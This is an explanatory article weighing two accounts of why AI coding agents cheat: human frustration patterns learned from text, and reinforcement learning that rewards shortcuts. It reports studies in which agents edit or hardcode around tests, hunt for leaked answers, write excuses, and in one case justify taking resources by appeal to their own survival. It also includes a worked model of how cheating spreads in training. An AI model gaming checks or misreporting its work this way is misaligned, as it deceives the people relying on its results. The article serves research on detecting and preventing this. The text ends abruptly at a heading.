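# Why AI agents cheat: human patterns learned from text or shortcuts rewarded in training

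## What are the two explanations of why AI agents cheat?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands and edit files, as well as write replies. Programmers now give agents whole tasks, and a task often counts as finished when the work passes an automatic test. Sometimes an agent passes the test without doing the task. Researchers have caught agents rewriting the tests, copying the answer from a file that a grader left accessible, and writing programs that recognise a test and return the output needed to pass it.

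There are two main explanations of why AI agents cheat. According to the script account, models learned from human writing that people who keep failing get frustrated, find an excuse and cut corners. According to the optimization account, developers train agents by rewarding results, which strengthens shortcuts that produce the right results, and no human-like frustration or excuse-making is involved.

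Suppose an agent must write a function f that fits a written description, under which f(2) equals 4. The test file has one check that requires f(2) to be 4 and another that requires it to be 5, so no honest solution can pass. The instructions forbid changing the tests. The agent submits a correct function and gets a failure message. After several more failed attempts, it opens the test file, changes the 5 to a 4 and adds a comment that the old value was a typo. It then resubmits, and both checks pass.

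The contradictory checks come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which includes hundreds of tasks with such checks, adapted from two existing benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. LiveCodeBench consists of self-contained programming puzzles, and SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, where a repair may involve many files. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. A "one-off" change gave a single test a wrong expected value, and a "conflicting" change added a copy of a test that contradicted the original. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the code with the known correct repair and with no repair, and discarded any test that passed in either case. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version.

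The agents could read and edit the test files, as programmers usually can, and had up to ten submissions, with feedback on what had failed. The instructions said "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". The strict version, used for the main results, also told the agent to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. An honest agent always fails these tasks, so an agent's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

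GPT-5, the strongest model that Zhong and colleagues tried, cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off ones. On the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles its rate was 2.9%. These figures describe models from 2025 and are history by now, but the variation within them is still instructive. With looser instructions, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting puzzles was 92%; the strict wording brought it down to 1%. Repeated failure mattered less than the running example might suggest. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating was there with a single submission. (An agent with a command line can of course run the tests itself, and watch them fail, before it submits anything.)

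### From text predictor to agent

Both explanations depend on how developers make an agent, and they point to different stages of the process.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Predicting a story well requires modeling its characters as well as its grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A model that had only been pretrained continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To do that, it had to represent what David wanted and what a person in his position might do about it. A pretrained model can continue the words of many such characters, both honest and dishonest.

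Next, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and bad ones less likely. This produces a persona, the character that the model speaks and acts as. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that this stage mostly selects and refines a character from those the model learned in pretraining. They say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this idea explains.

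The next stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more likely when the final result scores well. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup for programming. The model gets a copy of a software project from before a bug was fixed, along with a description of the bug. Hidden tests run when the model has finished, and the reward R is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. No human has to read the code, so the method works on a huge scale. But R doesn't depend on how the model got the tests to pass. A run that repairs the bug and a run that finds the official repair in a leftover file both get R = 1, and training strengthens the actions in both.

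The model only turns text into more text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness sends the model the task, and the model returns a response. If the response contains a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the running record (the context) and sends the whole record back. The loop ends when a response contains no command. Many current models also write out reasoning before they act. That reasoning joins the record, so it can influence the next step. Researchers can also read it, though it doesn't always accurately describe what produced the model's action.

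An episode is one run on one task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models in episodes of at most 15 minutes. After each episode, a grader that the agent couldn't access recomputed the right answer, and a second check searched the log for exploits. The harness normally discards the context when an episode ends. A past failure can therefore affect an ordinary agent in two ways: it is still in the context, or training on it changed the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. On its eighth attempt, the agent in the example has seven failures in its context, but it starts its next episode with none.

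### What counts as cheating

Cheating means getting credit for a task in a way that the agent was told, or could tell from its context, was not wanted. Calling this cheating does not imply that the agent knew it was doing wrong. Reward hacking is cheating that exploits a flaw in the test, score or reward used to measure success. Specification gaming means following the letter of an instruction or objective while defeating its purpose, whether or not any training reward is involved.

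The terms overlap, and a case from ImpossibleBench falls under all three. Faced with a test that required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 kept to the letter of the ban on editing tests and instead wrote a new type of object that counts as equal to any string. Specification gaming can also occur without cheating. Zhong and colleagues describe a 1998 report of an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves solutions by blind variation and selection, which had to land a simulated aircraft gently. It produced a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded zero, a perfect score. This was not cheating, because the program had been given no instructions and had no way to know what its designers wanted.

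NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating differently in a 2025 background page on cheating in evaluations. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood or should have understood. This definition suits someone who wants to know whether a score can be trusted, but it is too broad for explaining behaviour because it groups an agent that misread the task with one that broke a rule in plain view.

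Honest error can be hard to distinguish from cheating. In one ImpossibleBench task, a database component was supposed to use new option names instead of outdated ones, but the altered test passed only if the outdated name took precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that favoured the outdated name and explained that this preserved backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood. They count the run as cheating either way, so their cheating rates probably include some honest errors.

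Gui had to make a similar distinction for agents that look for an existing answer. He counts it as honest to browse a project's history with a routine command or to reproduce a repair memorized from training text. He counts it as cheating to search the version-control system's raw storage for a later repair, or to search the whole disk for a newer copy of the code.

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right outcome for the contradictory tests is to report the conflict and accept the failure. The original set-up made this awkward, because the instructions told the agent to stop but the harness required a fixed number of turns and kept sending back failures. Zhong and colleagues then added a real exit, a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run. With it, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%,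 and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So for some models, much of the measured cheating depended on having no accepted way to fail.

### The same run, explained twice

On the script account, the agent edited the test because it was following a pattern learned from human writing. That writing is full of people who fail at something repeatedly, complain, and decide that the task is unfair or the examiner made a mistake, and that a small liberty would only put things right. By the eighth attempt, the agent's context looks much like the middle of such a story. The assistant persona is helpful and follows rules, but its developers can't have specified what it does after seven failures at an impossible task. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that a model may fill such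 gaps with human behaviour it absorbed in pretraining, including emotional responses. On this account, the comment about a typo is part of the same pattern, as an excuse that comes just before the shortcut or along with it.

Some of the reasoning that models write fits this explanation well. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues quote GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, after it had failed 23 times on a hard problem that did have an honest solution: "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". Marks and colleagues observe that assistants often express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. Other research has found internal patterns that strengthen as failures accumulate, and has linked them to later cheating in some models.

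The optimization account places the cause later, in reinforcement learning. Suppose the model trained on many programming tasks, some of which had loopholes, such as a test file it could edit or a copy of the answer that nobody had removed. Runs that used a loophole scored as well as honest work, so training made those actions more likely. In this account, the agent in the example tries honestly first because honest code usually passes, and a shortcut helps most when honest code has already failed. Training of this kind can teach a model to switch to shortcuts after repeated failure, with the failure message as the cue. The model learned from human text to write the kind of comment programmers attach to any edit, including the typo comment, but that text did not cause it to cheat.

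Gui concludes that cheating is a "learned shortcut", which models acquire in training environments that leak the answer and carry over to one that doesn't. He gave nine current models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, after removing every later fix from the files and cutting off network access. Claude Opus 4.8 made no attempt that he counted as cheating, but nearly all the others searched for an answer that wasn't there. Their searching suggests a habit, but Gui inferred where it came from, because he tested finished models and had no record of what their training had rewarded.

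Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives better evidence about the cause, because the two models share their architecture and pretraining. R1-Zero's later training was mostly reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the test set-up in 0.6% of episodes and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Since all of their later training differs, this is strong evidence of a link between reinforcement learning and cheating, but weaker evidence about which part of the training matters.

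Both explanations predict much the same transcript. In Gui's records, the models typically began with honest work and started searching once it stalled. A desperate programmer would do the same, and so would a reward-trained system if shortcuts had earned reward mainly on hard tasks. It is also unclear how task difficulty affects cheating. Gui found attempts to cheat concentrated on the harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. They suspect that an agent needs to understand a complicated project before it can cheat in it. Reading more transcripts of this kind is unlikely to show which explanation is right, so each needs a claim that some other observation could refute.

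According to the script account, agents cheat because their situation has come to resemble the situations in which people cheat in text. If so, changing how close that resemblance is, without changing what training rewarded, should change how much agents cheat. For example, they should cheat less when the context shows fewer failures or reads less like a story of mounting frustration. A model that was never rewarded for a shortcut should still take one sometimes. The account is false if cheating depends only on what training rewarded and doesn't vary with how human the run of failures looks.

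According to the optimization account, agents cheat because training rewarded shortcuts, with no emotion-like step needed in between. If so, a model with the same pretraining and the same reinforcement learning, but with every loophole closed, should cheat far less. If it cheated just as often, the claim would be false. It would also be strong evidence against the claim if suppressing a frustration-like state reliably eliminated cheating and left the model's other abilities intact. A frustration-like state is an internal activation pattern that appears where a person would be frustrated or desperate.

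Neither account requires a model to feel anything. The optimization account doesn't involve feelings. Under the script account, a model only has to represent frustration well enough to continue the behaviour that goes with it, just as a calm novelist can write a convincing scene of panic. Anthropic states that its findings on emotion-related patterns do not show whether language models have subjective experiences.

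### What depends on the answer

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If agents cheat because they repeat human patterns learned from text, developers would try to change those patterns. Anthropic's researchers suggest teaching models not to associate failing software tests with desperation, and adding examples of resilience under pressure to the pretraining text. If agents cheat because training rewarded shortcuts, those changes target the wrong stage of training, and developers should look for loopholes in their training tasks instead.

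About half of the computer-use environments in which Anthropic trained its models either rewarded some form of hacking or left an opening for it, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a 2026 review of the two models' safety report. Older models had been unable to find the openings, and nobody had checked again with newer ones. Anthropic has since withdrawn the environments for repair. The review also reports that recent Claude models attempted reward hacking at rates of 20 to 28% during training, though Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for it only 0.06% of the time.

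The choice of explanation also affects how people watch for cheating. Someone who thinks agents copy human patterns of cheating will look for signs of strain in what the agent writes, but an agent using a well-practised shortcut would show none. Written reasoning does help. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits he recorded, and it often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. But a plausible rationale can also mislead. When Zhong and colleagues had Claude models review transcripts for cheating, the models caught 86 to 89% of the cases on the short puzzles but only 42 to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

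When agents cheat, test scores stop measuring ability and, as NIST notes, comparisons between models penalise those that do the task as intended. The behaviour also occurs outside research harnesses. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and test materials, to get the answers to an internal evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, 2026).

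## How could a model learn a human pattern of frustration and excuse-making from text?

The script account is true only if a model trained to predict text learns how people behave when they keep failing, retains this through the training that makes it an assistant, and then acts on it while repairing someone's software. There is a reasonable argument for each step, even though the account sounds far-fetched.

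### Why a text predictor would keep track of feelings

Knowing how a writer or character feels makes it easier to predict the next words of a text. Anthropic's post on emotion concepts gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. A character who feels guilty also makes different choices from one who feels in the right. A model that represents anger or guilt, and links each to what people do next, will predict human text better than one that doesn't, so a model can learn to do this without anyone deliberately training it to.

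The researchers found such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then ran the stories back through it and recorded the internal activity that went with each emotion. To check that these patterns tracked more than emotional vocabulary, they used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says how much Tylenol they have taken and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern got stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

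Training the assistant persona doesn't seem to erase these patterns. Anthropic reports that the model inherits them from pretraining and that later training changes how they activate. In Sonnet 4.5, later training strengthened "gloomy" and "broody" and weakened "exasperated", the closest to frustration of the reported changes. So persona training may have weakened one part of the script without removing the rest. The "desperate" pattern still rose with each failed attempt at an impossible programming task, and artificially strengthening it made the model cheat more.

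Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, who fills the gaps in a part with what he knows about people. Marks and colleagues argue that training would work this way because adapting a character the model can already write is an easier way to produce a good assistant than building a new source of goal-directed behaviour from scratch. Evolution similarly reshaped the same forelimb bones for different animals.

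The best evidence offered for learning from human text is behaviour that no developer would have rewarded. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. There is no obvious reason why reinforcement learning would teach a model to panic in a way that hurts its score, so human text is a much more plausible source. But this is evidence about emotional expression, and a model could copy human panic without copying human cheating.

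Marks and colleagues also raise the stranger possibility that the model simulates a whole story with the assistant in it, perhaps one in which a helpful character gradually becomes corrupt. The assistant could then cheat without being frustrated, because cheating would fit the plot. An agent on its eighth attempt might edit the test because this assistant would be fed up by now, or because this is the point in the story where somebody cheats. In the second case, training the persona to stay calm might not prevent the cheating.

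How far this holds for newer models is uncertain. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short version of the same argument, warns that models with longer and more intensive later training may become less like personas. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this during 2025, when that training grew a great deal, but they describe their impression as an intuition, and today's coding agents have had even more of that training.

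### What people do when they miss a goal

Even if a model can learn a human pattern and keep it, psychologists' findings on what people do when they fall short only partly match the sequence of failure, frustration, excuse and shortcut.

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 students a word game. In each of seven rounds, a student had one minute to make words from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do their best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could take $2 from an envelope of cash for each round in which they met it.

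Afterwards the students checked their own work, with a dictionary and plenty of time, and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made nine valid words. They put the workbooks and the answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, so lying looked safe. But an extra final round had given each student a unique set of letters, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without knowing anyone's name.

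| Group | Students | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds |
| Goal of nine words, with pay | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds |

A goal made lying more common even when meeting it earned nothing. The statistical support for that comparison is thin (p = 0.048, one-sided), and the difference between the paid and unpaid goals could easily be chance. The link between near misses and lying is more striking. Students who had a goal and sometimes lied had made an average of 7.46 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Anyone with an envelope could have taken all the money, but only one student took any, a single dollar, for a round that he or she admitted missing.

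Schweitzer and colleagues did not measure frustration. They explain the lying in terms of its psychological benefits and drawbacks. Claiming to have met a goal feels good, admitting a narrow miss hurts more than admitting a wide one, and a small lie is easier to justify. Most students never lied, even in the paid group. So the experiment supports a link between an unmet goal and a small, excusable lie. Evidence for the emotional part of the pattern, where failures pile up until someone snaps, has to come from other sources.

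In his theory of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually refrain from wrongdoing because they would condemn themselves for it, but that they can switch off this self-condemnation with excuses. They can appeal to a worthy purpose, give the act a harmless name or compare it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to an authority or spread it across a group. They can also play down the harm, dehumanise the victim or say the victim deserved it. An agent that calls its edit to a test a "typo fix" has given the act a harmless name and blamed whoever wrote the test. *Motivated to disengage*, a paper on moral disengagement, argues that wanting the reward only partly explains why high goals lead people to behave unethically.

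In 1957 the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued that most offenders accept ordinary norms but suspend them before the act through "techniques of neutralization", such as denying responsibility or condemning their accusers. Ozer and Nti (2026) note in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* that decades of research have shown that offenders commonly use such justifications, but that researchers still dispute whether the justifications cause the offence.

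Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008) that many people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Other research is consistent with this. When people rolled a die in private and earned more for higher numbers, they reported an average of 3.63. Honest reports would average 3.5, and reports from people who only wanted the most money would average 6.

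### How well the human findings have held up

The best-known test of the self-image theory has held up poorly. Mazar and colleagues asked 229 participants to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books from high school, then solve puzzles by finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10. Among participants who could misreport their scores, those who recalled books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 puzzles, compared with 2.77 for those who recalled the commandments. Participants who could not cheat solved about three, whichever list they recalled. The moral reminder appeared to have eliminated cheating.

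Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, using materials supplied by the original researchers and a protocol they had approved. In the main analysis, people with a chance to cheat claimed 0.11 *more* puzzles after the commandments than after the books, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. That interval rules out an effect anywhere near the original size. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted a related 2012 paper by Mazar, Ariely and three others, which had reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. Outside researchers had found evidence that the data in one of its experiments were fabricated.

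These failures concern what makes people cheat less, so they don't show that people never cheat a little or don't care about their self-image. The word-game study has had no comparable failure, but direct replications of it are hard to find, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

Whether these theories are true matters less for the script account than it would in psychology, because a model learns from what people write, and people write down what they believe. In an earlier version of the goal-setting work, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2002) ran eight studies in which people read about characters and judged those with unmet goals more likely to behave unethically than similar characters who had met their goals or were just doing their best. If that belief is common, it will appear often in novels, news reports and office gossip, and a model can learn it from them whether or not it's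 true of people.

### Stories about cheating and cheating itself

The main difficulty with this account is that text holds far more stories about cheating than records of it. A student who ticks the wrong box after making eight words doesn't write it down. People write reports of scandals, confessions and crime novels, and an author who wants readers to find a character's wrongdoing believable will supply a reason for it, often desperation. Someone who learned about cheating only from such writing would expect a build-up and a self-justifying speech. No one recorded either among the students in the word game.

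Models do reproduce stories in this way. Marks and colleagues began a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about a secret goal it should not reveal, and the model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them, so the model evidently supplied the secret that an AI in a story would have.

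Ozer and Nti of the University of Cincinnati found something similar when they gave seven models a human questionnaire on impatience. It offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, and the answers yield a discount rate, k, which is higher for more impatient people. Telling a model that it had failed several times, been criticised and become frustrated raised k 1.4-fold, but the increase disappeared when they excluded answer sheets with the same letter for every item. Asking a model to answer as if under pressure raised k 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when the model had already answered the questions once. Ozer and Nti think the models treated the repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, the models were acting out pressure in response to an apparent request, whereas merely describing frustration had very little effect.

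The difficulty doesn't refute the script account, but it changes what the account predicts. Models that learned how cheating really happens should cheat most on near misses, when a task is almost done, while models that learned how people describe cheating should cheat most when the situation looks hopeless. Existing tests are poorly suited to distinguishing these possibilities. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, for instance, an honest solution always passes four tests out of five, so every episode is both a near miss and hopeless.

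Marks and colleagues expect the assistant to draw on how AIs behave in text, because it presents itself as an AI. They list HAL 9000 and the Terminator as bad role models, and say that writing about earlier chatbots seems to influence the personas of current ones. That writing now includes many reports of AI agents gaming their tests, so a recent model could have learned the habit from those reports. It would still have learned this from text, but the behavior need not involve frustration.

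A model can behave like people without having copied them. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports on an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung, in which 20 models each ran a simulated vending business for a year. The models paid a fee for the text they processed, so deliberation cost money. Their reasoning logs showed that they weighed refund requests at first but later dismissed most of them, often without review. Soltes remarks that under similar constraints agents show the same short-sightedness as people. But the constraint alone may explain the behaviour, because any agent that pays to deliberate and seeks a profit has a reason to stop considering refunds, whether or not it has read about people doing the same.

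### Is an excuse evidence of the script?

Excuses in a model's reasoning look like the most direct sign of the human pattern. Ozer and Nti collected many of them. They followed the design of ImpossibleBench and wrote 20 small Python tasks in which one test out of five contradicted the description. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". They told the agents to follow the description and leave the test file alone, but they also said the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

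Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Most of the cheating was changing the solution to fit the bad test, and only Qwen and DeepSeek ever edited the test file. The models' reasoning often resembles the excuses of Sykes and Matza's offenders. In one episode, DeepSeek decided that the ban on editing tests was meant for normal cases and that this case was special. Qwen, after reading that a human auditor would review every change, reasoned that the auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

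Ozer and Nti accept that the models probably learned these phrases from human text. They don't see this as an objection, because a model that learned from people's stories of wrongdoing would repeat both the wrongdoing and the excuses. They may be right, but the excuses alone aren't enough to show it. The test in these tasks really is wrong, so an agent that writes "the test has a bug" has diagnosed the problem correctly, as any competent programmer would. The diagnosis becomes an excuse only when the agent uses it to override an instruction.

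The agents also described their cheating more openly than the human theories would suggest. In 34% of the cheating episodes, the agent wrote in its reasoning that what it was doing was a hack, hardcoding or cheating. People who protect their self-image avoid those words. Kimi K3, which Ozer and Nti tested later, cheated in 69% of its episodes, but in 84% of those it clearly explained the conflict to the user and asked for the test to be corrected. This looks more like openly following a wrong instruction than making excuses.

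Reward training can produce excuses too. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to favour one kind of answer, such as choosing a reward now over a larger one later. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model increasingly ignored the principles and, in its reasoning, twisted them to fit the answer it had learned to give. One model, trained to comply with harmful requests, reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism.

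A larger model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers scored 50 samples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within a point of the larger model's. The main prompt encouraged rationalisation, because it told the tested model to give its preferred answer before going through the principles. A more direct prompt usually produced the same trend, though a less smooth one.

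No task in this experiment involved repeated failure, and choosing between sums of money is not very frustrating. The excuses grew because training had built a habit that conflicted with the instructions. Llama surely learned how to rationalise from human text, but the reward determined which behaviour it rationalised. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests by any means would face the same conflict if it were told not to change the tests.

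An excuse that comes before an act may not have helped cause it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, compares some written reasoning to a "defense attorney" who argues for a conclusion that the model has already reached by a shortcut. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside and found that their reasoning did not reliably predict their final decision. It also found that models were more honest when they reasoned before answering, and more so the longer they reasoned. We would expect the opposite if models became dishonest mainly by talking themselves into it. But these dilemmas were hypothetical, and an agent that has just failed eight times may reason differently.

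An excuse is therefore fairly good evidence of where a model got its language, but poor evidence of why it cheated. An excuse with no practical use would be more informative. In a separate set of written dilemmas, DeepSeek justified using another team's computing capacity by saying that a one-day delay seemed minor compared with its own survival. A decision about computing capacity doesn't call for an appeal to survival, but Ozer and Nti had just told the model to assume human impulses, including a drive for self-preservation, so they had more or less supplied the excuse.

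### What the account predicts

If the script account is right, signs of failure should lead to cheating, and some evidence supports this. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues extracted a "going badly" pattern from everyday stories with no cheating in them, and it rose over the turns before models cheated. Among the three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment, a history of repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, though they had not planned that comparison. Their preregistered test combined failure with a threat of shutdown, and its result did not survive correction for multiple testing. The threat alone made no difference (67%), which counts somewhat against the account, because fiction has many characters who will do anything to stay alive. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may recognise a shutdown threat as a test.

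The cheating stopped when one added sentence said that the description took priority over the tests and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. With this sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes, even with a history of failure. This suggests that the agents had been resolving an ambiguous instruction in favour of the tests rather than acting out of frustration. A supporter of the script account can reply that the sentence also removed the failure. The agent could now succeed by reporting the conflict, so the story would no longer lead to cheating.

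The account also predicts that cheating should usually come with the kinds of excuses people make. This prediction is loose, because when Anthropic strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical. The absence of an excuse therefore wouldn't count for much against the account. In the written dilemmas, answers that chose a shortcut contained an average of 3.23 neutralization techniques, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. This support for the account needs care as well, because an honest answer has nothing to excuse, so a wide gap was almost guaranteed.

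Cheating should also vary with the persona, even if the weights and the task stay the same. The seven models chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 dilemmas when they answered as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when told to assume human impulses such as stress and frustration. Nearly all of those 64 came from DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in either role, and it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals in the human role, yet it cheated in 86% of the coding tasks. This would be hard to explain if one character with stable traits produced both the answers and the cheating, though people also act against their stated principles. A test of whether persona affects cheating therefore has to change the persona of a working agent and measure what it does, because asking the persona what it would do isn't enough.

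The two accounts differ most clearly on when cheating should first appear. Reward training can explain why a model cheats after failures and makes excuses for it. It could even explain cheating that varies with persona, if the rewarded habit were tied to the assistant's usual role, but it can't explain cheating that was there before any reward. If the script comes from text, a model that has only been pretrained, or has had persona training but no reward for results, should already cheat sometimes when its context fills up with failures. Anthropic traced emotion patterns back to pretraining, which shows that the materials for the script are present at that stage, but not that the model already acts on them.

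## How does reinforcement learning produce cheating without emotion?

According to the optimization account, cheating spreads during training if a model cheats at least occasionally and cheating earns reward more often than honest work does. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, so this explanation doesn't depend on frustration.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two strategies for programming tasks: it can write an honest solution, or it can edit the test. Let x be the share of episodes in which it uses a given strategy, r the average reward that the strategy earns, and η the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. A simple rule for one step of training is

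x′ ∝ x · exp(ηr)

The rule multiplies each strategy's share by exp(ηr) and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The strategy that earns more reward gets the larger multiplier, so its share grows and the other's shrinks.

Suppose a model initially cheats 1% of the time. Cheating always passes, so its reward is 1. The tasks are hard, and honest work passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each step multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.1)/exp(0.01) = exp(0.09), so the log-odds rise by 0.09. They start at ln(1/99), or about −4.6, and take about 51 steps to reach zero, the point at which cheating and honest work are equally common.

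| Training step | Episodes with cheating | Episodes that pass the test | Episodes that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 9.9% |
| 25 | 9% | 18% | 9.1% |
| 51 | 50% | 55% | 5.0% |
| 75 | 90% | 91% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% | 0.1% |

The pass rate keeps rising while the model solves fewer and fewer tasks, so anyone who watched only the pass rate would conclude that the model was learning to program.

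How fast cheating grows depends on the gap between the two rewards. If honest work passed 90% of the time, the log-odds of cheating would rise by 0.01 a step, and cheating would need about 460 steps to reach 50%. If a guard on the test file caught most edits and cheating passed only 5% of the time, cheating would slowly disappear.

Real training uses sampled responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1-Zero with a method called GRPO. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and a program scores them. Subtracting the group's average score from a response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the response's advantage, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives an update for GRPO much like the rule above. In that update, a response's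 new probability is its probability under a reference model times an exponential that is larger if the response passed. The main difference is that the exponent changes with the current pass rate, whereas the example keeps η fixed.

In GRPO, if 15 honest attempts at a hard task fail and one cheat passes, the cheat's advantage is nearly 4 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 responses to an easy task pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating mainly where honest work fails, which could teach a model to work honestly on tasks it can do and cheat on the rest.

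The advantage also applies to a response as a whole. If an agent fails seven times, writes a comment about a typo, edits the test and passes, training makes the entire sequence more likely. That includes the excuse in the comment, even if it had no influence on the edit.

### When does the wrong strategy win?

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) compare GRPO to natural selection, with strategies in place of species and reward in place of fitness. They trained a small Qwen model to write Python while deliberately corrupting the reward. The outcome depended on J, the share of correct solutions that passed the check minus the share of wrong solutions that passed. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. Their theory predicts that as long as J is above zero, errors in the check only slow learning.

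Few tests pass wrong answers more often than right ones, but training can bring a test to that point if it has a loophole, because a model can learn to exploit a loophole but not random noise. For example, a test might pass 90% of correct solutions and reject every wrong one except a single hack, which always passes. While the hack is rare, J (the pass rate for correct solutions minus the pass rate for wrong ones) is close to 0.9. But the hack earns more reward on average than correct work, so its share grows until nearly every wrong answer is the hack. The test then passes nearly all wrong answers, and J falls to about −0.1.

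Hacks can spread even when correct answers pass the check just as reliably. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) assumes a check that never rejects a correct answer. Two strategies with equal rewards would keep the same ratio forever in the worked example, but the ratio may shift in a neural network because both strategies depend on the same weights, so a change that favours one affects the other.

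Their condition uses three directions of change in the weights: s_H, s_G and s_N, which raise the probability of hacks, correct answers and rejected answers respectively. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. That share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and for given directions it grows as hacks become more common, so cheating can lead to more cheating. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For instance, getting better at reading test files might help an agent debug honestly, but help it even more to hard-code the expected output. If the first term is negative enough, the hacks' share shrinks.

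Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell. They prove that nobody can detect hacks from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, responses, rewards and everything computed from them. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. (Someone who reads the code and knows what it should do has information from outside that record.)

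### Why the starting rate matters

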